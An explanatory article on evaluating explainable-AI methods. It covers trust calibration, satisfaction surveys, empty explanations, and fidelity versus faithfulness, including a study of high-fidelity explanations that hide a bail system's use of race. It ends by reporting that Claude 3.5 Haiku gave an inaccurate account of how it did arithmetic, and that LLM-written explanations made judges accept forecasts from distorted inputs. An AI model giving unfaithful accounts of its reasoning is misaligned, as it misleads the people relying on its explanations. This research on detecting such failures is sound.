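# How to judge explanations of automated systems: calibrated trust and perceived trustworthiness

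## What explanations, trust and trustworthiness are

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to tell people why an automated system produced its output. The need comes mostly from machine learning. A neural network that sorts photographs or scores loan applications uses millions of numerical settings learned in training, and people can't find the reason for an output just by reading those settings. In this field, an explanation is information that a person receives about why or how the system produced an output. Researchers and developers often recommend explanations because they make users trust a system more. But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, so the field needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

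A clinician is looking at a magnified photograph of a mole. A program gives the mole a high score for melanoma and overlays a heat map showing in red the pixels that contributed most to the score. What would make that heat map a good explanation?

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried a more elaborate version of this set-up with 116 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed images on their own, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis plus an explanation, which listed the signs of melanoma the program had detected and outlined where they were on the mole. The diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could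 easily be due to chance. The explanation had a much larger effect on trust, raising the clinicians' ratings by 17.5%. They also agreed with the program slightly more often. Where it was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, although this rise was not statistically significant. The mean trust rating was almost the same when the program's confidence was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96), even though the screen now displayed its level of confidence.

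In this study, the explanation would count as a success for a hospital that wanted its staff to accept the program, but it did almost nothing to reduce wrong diagnoses. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists and an improved program had a more favorable result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain diagnoses and 82.7% with explained ones. In both studies the explained round came last and reused images from the round before, so familiarity may account for part of the changes.

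### Kinds of explanation

Feature weights give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best known are Shapley values, which come from game theory and became common in machine learning through a method called SHAP. In principle, calculating them means revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each input with the average change it makes to the output. For a refused loan, the weights might show that two missed payments lowered the score by 40 points and a steady job raised it by 15.

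Heat maps do a similar job for images. A technique called Grad-CAM colours each region by its influence on the output, with warmer colours for greater influence. It is popular in dermatology. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explained skin-cancer tools, and Grad-CAM in seven. A heat map shows which regions influenced the output, but the viewer has to work out why. According to Chanda and colleagues, a clinician who finds a real sign of melanoma inside the red patch tends to assume that the program responded to that sign, when it may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the same spot. If she finds nothing there, she can't tell what the score is based on. Experts often disagree with heat maps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial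 Intelligence*, professionals who interpret X-ray images disagreed with an AI system's heat maps 45.8% of the time.

Other explanations use examples. The program retrieves earlier images that resemble the new one, along with their diagnoses, and the clinician compares them with the new image. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent to them if they had earned £3,000 more.

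Written reasons, such as the list of melanoma signs in the clinicians' study, state the case for an output in sentences. A language model can write reasons for almost any output, including one it reached in a different way. Opinions differ on whether that matters. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 research seminar talk in which the computer scientist Peter Clark defined an explanation as a well-founded argument that a conclusion is valid. He accepted that such an argument need not reflect what the model did. Many language models also display step-by-step reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. Readers cannot tell whether it is faithful from how plausible it sounds, though they will naturally take it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

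### Four things that go by the name of trust

Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what people expect of it, whatever anyone believes. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy the system seems to a particular person, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Trust is a person's belief that the system will do what they expect, together with a willingness to accept the risk that it will not. Reliance is acting on the system's output.

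The element of risk comes from older work on trust between people. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a definition from sociology in which one party trusts another if it believes the other will act in its interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. On this definition, trust requires a possible loss. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later research builds on, likewise define trust as an attitude that people hold under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Some writers would keep the word "trust" for people and say that we only rely on tools, because a tool that breaks may disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. Wischnewski,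 Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, report this distinction but add that users often attribute intentions to automated systems anyway, which is a fair reason for studying their attitude as trust.

Each of the four can change while the others stay put.

- Trustworthiness: the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew, who had no inkling of it, let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The system had become worse, and the crew trusted it and followed it as before.
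- Perceived trustworthiness: a clinician reads a favourable trial of a melanoma program and now thinks better of it. She is still unwilling to stake a patient's health on it, and she does not use it.
- Trust: a colleague faces a lawsuit over a missed melanoma. The clinician thinks the program exactly as accurate as she did last week, but she no longer wants to bear the risk of its errors. Hospital rules oblige her to follow it, so her behaviour stays the same.
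- Reliance: the clinic is short-staffed and she has no time to open the program, although she trusts it as much as ever. Lee and See give this as a reason not to read trust off behaviour, along with cases where using the automation costs more effort than it saves.

The first case is the difficult one for anyone evaluating explanations, because no questionnaire given to the crew would have revealed the fault.

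Jacovi and colleagues argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, such as make correct diagnoses or ignore race in its decisions. They call this the contract, meaning the stated or implied behaviour that the user counts on. A program might fulfil the contract "tell melanomas from ordinary moles" but break it for lesions on the soles of the feet, where dermatologists look for different signs and training images are scarce. In their own example, a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation reveals that its errors follow a pattern and it does better for some groups of people than for others. Although the model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, a user who knows the pattern can now trust it on some cases and ignore it on the rest.

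### Misuse and disuse

People may trust a system or not, and the system may be trustworthy or not, which gives four combinations. In two of them, trust doesn't match trustworthiness. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation calls these misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, in which people leave a task to a machine that can't do it well and stop checking. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped.

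| | The system can do the task | The system cannot do the task |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Appropriate reliance: a clinician follows a correct diagnosis | Misuse: the *Royal Majesty*'s crew stays with a faulty navigation system |
| The person does not trust it | Disuse: operators in paper mills reject automated controllers that could have helped them | Appropriate rejection: a clinician overrules a score that rests on an ink mark |

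Operators sometimes have good reason for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers overlook how rare the danger is. If an alarm catches every real fault but also goes off by mistake in 5% of normal hours, and a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, operators will hear about fifty false alarms for each true one. They will learn to ignore the alarm, and they will usually be right. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people who still work alongside the machine. Explaining individual outputs to users will do little about abuse, because it results from decisions that designers and managers made.

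Lee and See made the scheme a matter of degree. They plot a person's trust against the automation's capability and draw a diagonal where the two match. The area above the line is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. Overtrust doesn't always lead to misuse, since someone may trust a bad system but have no time to use it, and so come to no harm. Lee and See use "distrust" to mean only that a person trusts the automation less than its capability warrants. Jacovi and colleagues reserve the word for a person who believes that the system may act against their interest and refuses to be exposed to it. They distinguish this person from one who has formed no view.

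The table shows why more trust cannot be the goal in itself. An explanation that raises trust in all cases moves people upwards in both columns. This corrects disuse in the left column, but in the right column it leads people who were right to distrust the system to misuse it.

### How appropriate trust became an aim

This concern is older than explainable AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when studies of computerised decision aids found that users accepted advice that was clearly wrong. A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke showed that the parts of trust are only loosely connected: information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Research on matching trust to a system's ability nevertheless grew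 more slowly than research on promoting trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues still found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust".

Appropriate trust became an official goal of explainable AI in August 2016, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme. The programme's aim, according to the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), was to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its intended users included an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for investigation, many of them false alarms, and an operator who must decide on which missions to use an autonomous vehicle. Both need to know when the system will fail so that they can trust it appropriately. The programme's manager presented the plan to bidders the next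 day. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), show a user who starts by asking "When can I trust you?" and ends up able to say "I know when to trust you".

Gunning also listed what the programme might measure: users' satisfaction with the explanation, understanding of the system, task performance, "appropriate future use and trust", and, for extra credit, ability to find and correct the system's errors. DARPA conceded that measuring how well explanations work was itself a research problem.

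Many researchers settled for the simpler question of how much users trusted the system with and without an explanation. Even the programme's own language had shifted three years on, when the summary in Gunning and Aha (2019), *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, described teams assessing how well explanations "improve user understanding, user trust, and user task performance". The wording of one summary is slight evidence, but the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues also suggests that the simpler question was common. They wanted studies that had tried to match trust to a system's ability, and they had to exclude any that merely compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers, though they discarded others for unrelated reasons,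 such as having no human participants. A 2026 paper, *Multimodal skin lesion classification for early cancer diagnosis using deep learning*, still recommends heat maps partly because they can increase clinicians' trust in the tool.

Researchers also haven't agreed on what to measure instead. At the 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised, Timo Speith reported that a review of 160 publications had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations. Much of the disagreement involves four broader criteria. The first is users' approval, which means that people find the explanation clear and satisfying and trust the system more because of it. The second is accuracy, which means that the explanation correctly describes how the system behaves or how it produced the output, whether or not anyone likes it. The third, which is more demanding, is that the explanation leads people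 to trust the system where it deserves trust and to withhold trust where it does not. The fourth is that the explanation improves decisions, for example by helping a clinician miss fewer melanomas and remove fewer harmless moles than she would have without it.

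## Judging explanations by how much users trust and like them

One reason to judge explanations by how much users trust and like them is that distrust can keep people from using a helpful program. Suppose clinicians miss 20 of every hundred melanomas when working alone, but would miss 12 with a program's help. If they distrust the program and use it for only a quarter of their patients, it prevents about two misses instead of eight. An explanation that persuaded them to use it for every patient would prevent six more, without any change to the program.

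Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recall in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that developers of early medical expert systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis without justification. They suggest that the "most powerful and direct" test of a system with explanations may be how readily its prospective users adopt it.

An explanation also works only if its reader can understand it. A complete printout of a neural network's settings would be accurate, but a clinician would learn nothing from it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the person already knows and is trying to do. They propose that satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model (a working idea of how the system behaves), which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If they are right, a user's dissatisfaction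 is an early sign that an explanation will not bring these benefits.

Ratings are also easy to collect. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no answer key, and researchers can use the same statements whether the explanation was a heat map or a paragraph. The argument for relying on ratings is most persuasive when separate evidence has already shown that the system does its job well, because then the hospital's only remaining problem is getting people to use it.

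### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman and colleagues wrote a widely used questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users rate how much they agree, among other things, that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete and is useful to their goals. They also rate whether it lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. This is very close to what DARPA wanted from explanations, but the rating only measures whether users feel able to judge.

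The team tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones by asking eight students and junior researchers to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. They scored 30 on average, against 42.75 for the good ones. With so few raters, this large difference fell just short of statistical significance. The scale can probably detect an explanation with obvious faults, but the test did not include a fluent explanation that lacked substance.

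Trust questionnaires vary more. Hoffman and colleagues reduce them to two basic questions: whether you trust the machine's outputs and whether you would follow its advice. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the satisfaction scale alongside a longer trust scale with six statements about trust and five about distrust. Other researchers ask for agreement with a single statement. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review, gives the example "I trust this AI system to assess the fat content of food". That statement at least specifies what the system is trusted to do, unlike a general question about trust.

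Healthcare studies measure users' confidence in a system far more often than their reliance on it. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. They define trust as perceived confidence in a system's competence, and about 30 of the studies measured it. Only two dealt with reliance, and neither observed anyone relying on a system. One asked participants whether they would hand over decisions to the system, and in the other, users brought up reliance when they gave their opinions.

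Only two studies count as measuring reliance because the reviewers defined it narrowly, as willingness to give the machine control. Around ten other studies recorded behavior such as how often participants changed their answers or agreed with the system, which the reviewers classed as a measure of the explanation's persuasiveness. The reviewers think few studies measure reliance because most test a prototype once, while reliance develops over repeated use, and because nobody has settled who is responsible when a clinician follows bad advice.

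The same review gives reasons to doubt that ratings are comparable. Most of the studies wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from earlier work. One study found that people who are easily satisfied in general were also more satisfied with the explanations, so a difference between two small groups may come from who was in each group. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

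### How closely explanations and trust go together

Explanations do not reliably win users' trust, so a designer who aims only for approval may not get it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. This means that about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation) goes along with variation in explainability. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds they give in the text.

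Atf and Lewis also estimate that about 78% of the variation among the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Explanations may raise trust a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular system.

Even the weak correlation is hard to interpret. Some researchers measure explainability by asking users about it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for example, treats it as a perception rather than a technical property. When the same person rates both explainability and trust, a general liking for the system can raise both scores. Trust may also have little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents detailed calculations of their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detail, but they trusted the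 tool largely because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

None of these figures measures whether the systems deserved the trust they received. Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on trustworthiness, which they can control, even if users' trust doesn't immediately follow.

### Miller's two objections

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) argues that comparing trust ratings with and without an explanation cannot show that the explanation is good. Miller's first objection is that a rise in trust is good only if the system merits it, so a good explanation of a poor system should make people trust that system less.

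He proposes varying the system's trustworthiness on purpose. Researchers could build two versions of the melanoma program, one with random errors added, and give both the same kind of explanation. Suppose trust in each version starts at 4 out of 7. If explanations raise it to 5 for both, they have only made the program more appealing. If trust rises to 5 for the good version and falls to 3 for the bad one, the explanations have helped people tell the two apart. An experiment that used only the good version couldn't distinguish these cases, because trust would rise from 4 to 5 in both.

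Miller also objects that scales measure the trust people report (perceived trust), not the trust they show by relying on a machine when they have something to lose (demonstrated trust). He cites experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions. To measure demonstrated trust, he recommends having participants first get to know two automated agents of different quality. For each new task, they then choose which agent will act for them before seeing what either would do. A cash bonus can depend on the outcome.

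The first objection is more damaging. Replacing ratings with behaviour does not answer it, because more reliance on a bad system is no better than more trust in it. Behaviour, like ratings, is also an imperfect sign of trust, as the case of the short-staffed clinic showed. Miller accepts that no single measure is correct, and would ideally use questionnaires, interviews and reliance together.

### Explanations with nothing in them

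A placebic explanation is a text that has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the system. The name comes from a 1978 study in which the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested how people at a photocopier responded to someone who asked to use it to copy five pages. According to the summary in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, a randomised trial of persuasive messages, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copier, 93% agreed.

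People accepted empty reasons only when the favour was small. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. A clinician deciding whether to cut out a mole has much more at stake than a person at a photocopier, so the result may not apply to the clinician.

Studies of automated systems have had mixed results. In a small 2019 experiment, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations of nutrition advice raised reported trust about as much as real ones. Bingjie Liu later found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human rather than a machine.

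*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared people's ratings with what they had learned in two experiments. Participants recruited online practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Everyone then solved new puzzles without help and was scored on speed and number of moves.

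The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for those with empty explanations and 0.110 for those with none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The test scores came from just 70 people, because the researchers discarded unfinished and careless attempts. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups, so someone relying on a survey alone might have concluded that the three versions were equally good.

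The second experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), was larger and used a less familiar task. Its 189 participants, in three equal groups, chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct answer. One group also read empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Another read useful ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. All participants then completed ten more cases without explanations.

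In this test, participants were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 years after empty ones and 2.87 years after none. Useful explanations clearly led to smaller errors than empty ones, but their only clear advantage over no explanation was in the bonus money participants earned for accuracy. Yet the two groups that read explanations were about equally satisfied with the program, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

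This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can miss a real difference in what people learned, though that depends on what the survey asks. Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the program were about enjoyment. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand, and those who found them more helpful made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But they had already seen their errors and bonuses, so they may have rated the explanations higher because they had done well. These ratings also did not differ significantly between the useful explanations and the empty ones.

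Shymanski and colleagues predicted that empty explanations would please people more than no explanation, but found no significant difference in either experiment.

### Well-written explanations that did not help

Language models have made it easy to produce explanations that read well. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations are also useful. The team trained a program to forecast the weekly electricity consumption of one household near Paris, calculated Shapley values for each forecast, and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turn these values into short written explanations. In the team's earlier study, an automated grader had given explanations from these two models average scores of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

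The new study collected 2,730 judgments on five tasks, covering 60 weeks of forecasts. The same two language models made the judgments, standing in for non-expert readers. They received the forecast and its data, with or without the text, and reported their confidence from 1 to 5. The results are therefore evidence about how these models respond to explanations, and are only suggestive about human readers.

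| What the judge had to do | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far wrong a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Do the same, in a test that added a placebo text | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how a forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error in a new week after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from normal inputs was reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
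| Recognise that a forecast from distorted inputs was unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out modest benefits, particularly in the fourth row, where the texts accompanied the examples but not the new week. Still, one might have expected texts rated so highly for quality to help more.

The placebo in the second task was an explanation written for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raises confidence. Their numbers support this only weakly, because any effect of the text is small. Mean confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase was significant for the right text and borderline for the wrong one, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two texts. In the first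 task, confidence went from 3.81 with data alone to 3.92 with the right text added, and the text's added effect was not significant. Most of the increase in that task had come earlier, when the judges received the Shapley values and the program's accuracy statistics together.

The fifth task, in the last two rows of the table, produced the clearest result. The researchers distorted the record of past consumption that the program used, making cold weeks look low and warm weeks look high, so the inputs were unlike anything in its training data. They asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. With the text, the judges caught half as many bad forecasts as without it. The language models that wrote the explanations had described the distorted inputs as if they made sense, although a winter week with very low electricity use should have looked odd.

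In both rows, the text made judges more willing to call a forecast reliable. This helped slightly on normal inputs but did harm on distorted ones. Testing only on ordinary weeks would have missed the harm, as would grading the texts only on how well they read. In some experiments with people, explanations also made participants more likely to accept wrong advice. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that optimising explanations for qualities such as fluency may amount to optimising them to persuade, a greater danger when approval becomes a training target.

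### Approval as a necessary check

Defenders of ratings can accept these results but argue that approval is necessary, though not sufficient. Miller grants that nobody would want an explanation that made people rely on a system while they reported that they did not trust it. Shymanski and colleagues likewise want to keep surveys and add performance tests. On this view, researchers should first check that people can follow an explanation and are willing to use it, and only then spend money on testing whether it helps.

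The reply is right about understanding but less convincing about trust and liking. If clinicians report that they cannot make sense of a heat map, its designers have a problem however accurate it is, and asking is the quickest way to find out. But an explanation that reveals that a melanoma program has been responding to ink marks ought to lower trust. It may also annoy everyone who hoped to use the program, so a rule that explanations must first win approval would exclude it.

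Low ratings for clarity are a good reason to revise an explanation, but high ratings for trust or satisfaction are only weak evidence in its favour. Trust ratings are more informative when researchers also know how well the system performs and ask more than once, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend. Researchers could then find, for example, that clinicians' trust stayed the same after the program made several visible mistakes, a problem that a single questionnaire at the end would miss.

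## Judging explanations by their accuracy about the system

People who judge explanations by accuracy think an explanation should be true of the system, and that its effect on trust should not count for or against it. For example, a hospital needs to know if its melanoma program has been responding to ink marks, even if the news lowers trust in the program. The effect on trust also depends on who reads the explanation. Suppose an accurate explanation shows that the program gives weight to the patient's age. One clinician finds this reassuring, because melanoma becomes more common with age. Another worries that the program will miss melanomas in young patients.

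*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defends a strict version of this view. It separates plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning behind the output. The paper describes a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. Convincing but false reasons may be the worst outcome, because the judge will take them for the program's real ones.

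Some researchers want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the system's reasoning, because anyone who understood the system well enough to check an explanation would not need it. They also oppose comparing explanations with the reasons an expert would give. If a system reaches a wrong answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to include that reason.

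Jacovi and Goldberg also do not count better user decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would believe the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the rest. But every heat map would be unfaithful, because the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the classifier produced its output.

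This example shows that an explanation can be useful without being accurate, but it does not show that accuracy matters more than usefulness. A hospital might find such a heat map useful as a warning. It would not help anyone who needed to know the actual reason for the classifier's decision, such as a developer trying to fix the classifier or a person contesting the decision.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

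Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process behind a system's output. Fidelity measures only how often the explanation, when used as a simple model, gives the same output as the system.

Fidelity is easiest to define for explanations made of rules, such as "if the defendant has missed a court date, then risky". Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write B for the system, E for the explanation and x for a case, such as one defendant. The expected disagreement between explanation and system is

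L(E, B) = 𝔼[ℓ(E(x), B(x))]

Here 𝔼 means the average over the cases the system receives. In the simplest version, ℓ is 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ. Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). If the rules and the system give different outputs for 20 of 1,000 defendants, fidelity is 98%.

The formula contains only outputs, so it gives the same result for two systems that reach the same outputs in different ways. Researchers who treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness must also assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption.

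### How researchers test each

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. About half of the groups deal at least partly with whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. The review calls this property "fidelity" and uses "output faithfulness" for agreement between outputs.

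Fidelity is simple to test. Researchers run the explanation's rules and the system on held-out cases and count how often the two agree. If the explanation is meant for a single output, they count agreement only on cases similar to the one explained. A heat map can't produce outputs, so researchers can instead show people the input and the heat map and ask them to predict what the system did.

Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody has a record of the system's reasoning to compare with the explanation. The most common approach is to cover parts of the input, such as a mole photograph, and see how the output changes. If the heat map is faithful, covering the parts it marks as most important should sharply lower the melanoma score, and covering the least important parts should hardly change it. The test can mislead when two regions carry the same information, because covering one may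 change nothing even though the program was using it. The score may also drop simply because a photograph with missing patches is unlike any of the training images. Some researchers therefore remove the same regions from all the training images and train a new program. This makes the missing patches familiar, but the new program may have learned to rely on something else.

In another test, researchers scramble the settings that a neural network learned in training. If the heat map looks much the same afterwards, it can't have depended on what the network learned. They can also apply an explanation method to a system whose reasoning they already know, such as a small decision tree, and check whether the explanation matches that reasoning.

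Many tests compare explanations with a known right answer. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that used such tests, but 69 of them took the right answer from human annotations, which measures plausibility rather than accuracy about the system. If a program responds to rulers in skin photos, a heat map that correctly highlights a ruler would score poorly on a test based on dermatologists' annotations, because they would not have marked the ruler.

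The review also found 34 publications that proposed ways to compare the outputs of a complex model with those of a simple model standing in for it, but only three that proposed ways to compare the two models' reasons for their outputs.

Few of the tests come with a threshold for a good score. Jacovi and Goldberg think a pass or fail would be pointless. Any explanation simpler than the system leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it goes wrong. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, and whether it is faithful enough for the purpose.

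### A perfect match that misleads

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that an explanation with high fidelity can still be misleading. They call an explanation misleading if it leads people to trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. In their mathematical analysis, they assume that people judge a system by the features in its explanation. Users want to see some features, such as a defendant's record of missed court dates, and forbid others, such as race.

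Their first theorem states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading in this sense. The proof needs only two features.

1. Let x₁ be a feature that users want and x₂ a feature that they forbid. The value of x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ is always equal to x₁.
2. The system uses only the forbidden feature. It outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
3. The explanation mentions only the wanted feature: the output is 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
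4. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case, the explanation and the system always agree. So L(E, B) = 0, and fidelity is 100%.

A user sees the wanted feature in the explanation and no forbidden one, so she accepts a system she would have rejected if she had seen its actual rule.

Real features rarely match perfectly, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. A misleading explanation exists whenever

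L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

In this formula, E is the best explanation of any kind, and ε₊ is the most disagreement that users will tolerate. The term ε_R is the disagreement between the system and the best substitute that satisfies users' wishes about features. The term ε_A is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that substitute must also satisfy those wishes. Suppose L(E, B) and ε_R are both 1% and ε_A is 0.5%. Then some explanation that looks acceptable to users disagrees with the system in at most 3.5% of cases, and it could mislead anyone who accepts a fidelity of 96.5%. These numbers will be small whenever the permitted features reveal the forbidden one, as a postcode may reveal a person's race.

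### Law students and the bail system

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a system should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of forbidden features. The students most wanted the system to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

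The researchers built a system that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. It classified 83% of held-out defendants correctly. Its rules were readable, so the researchers could show some participants exactly how it worked. They also produced three high-fidelity explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

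| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court record included | Fidelity | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily come from one or two students, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to be due to chance. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most students in the bottom two groups evidently still treated the listed features as the system's reasons.

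The other six students could explore several explanations of the same system with a tool that can show, for example, how the system treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system. Results from six people without a comparison group can't establish that exploration protects users, though asking about race could plausibly expose a system that uses it.

### Whether the result also counts against faithfulness

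The study is evidence against fidelity as a standard, but not against faithfulness. The two explanations without race and gender did not describe what the system did, so they would fail a good test of faithfulness. The real rules were the only completely faithful account participants saw, and nearly everyone who read them rejected the system. The explanation with all four features was partly unfaithful, since the system ignored jail and court records. Its readers reached the same verdict as those who saw the real rules, presumably because it still showed that the system used race and gender.

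A simple intervention would have exposed the misleading explanations. The tester changes only a defendant's race and checks whether the output changes. In the two-feature proof, the equivalent is an invented case in which x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The system outputs 0, while the explanation predicts 1. No such case occurs in the data, so ordinary fidelity doesn't measure the difference. Adding invented cases to the fidelity measure would bring it much closer to a test of faithfulness, but the tester would have to run the system on those cases, which a defendant or an outside critic usually can't do.

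Faithfulness has a related weakness. Suppose a bail system uses postcodes, which closely track race. A faithful explanation would mention postcodes and leave out race. Students who looked mainly for race and gender might well approve the system, although its decisions would be nearly the same as those of a system that used race directly. The system would meet a contract that only forbids it from using race as an input. If the contract instead requires that race make no difference to who goes free, a true description of the process is not enough to check this, and someone has to look at the outcomes for each group.

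### The reasoning that language models display

Language models can also explain themselves in a way that matches their outputs but not how they produced them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Along with ordinary addition, the model used something like a memorised table of rough sums. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method always gives the right answer, so a test that compared only outputs would not show that the explanation was inaccurate.

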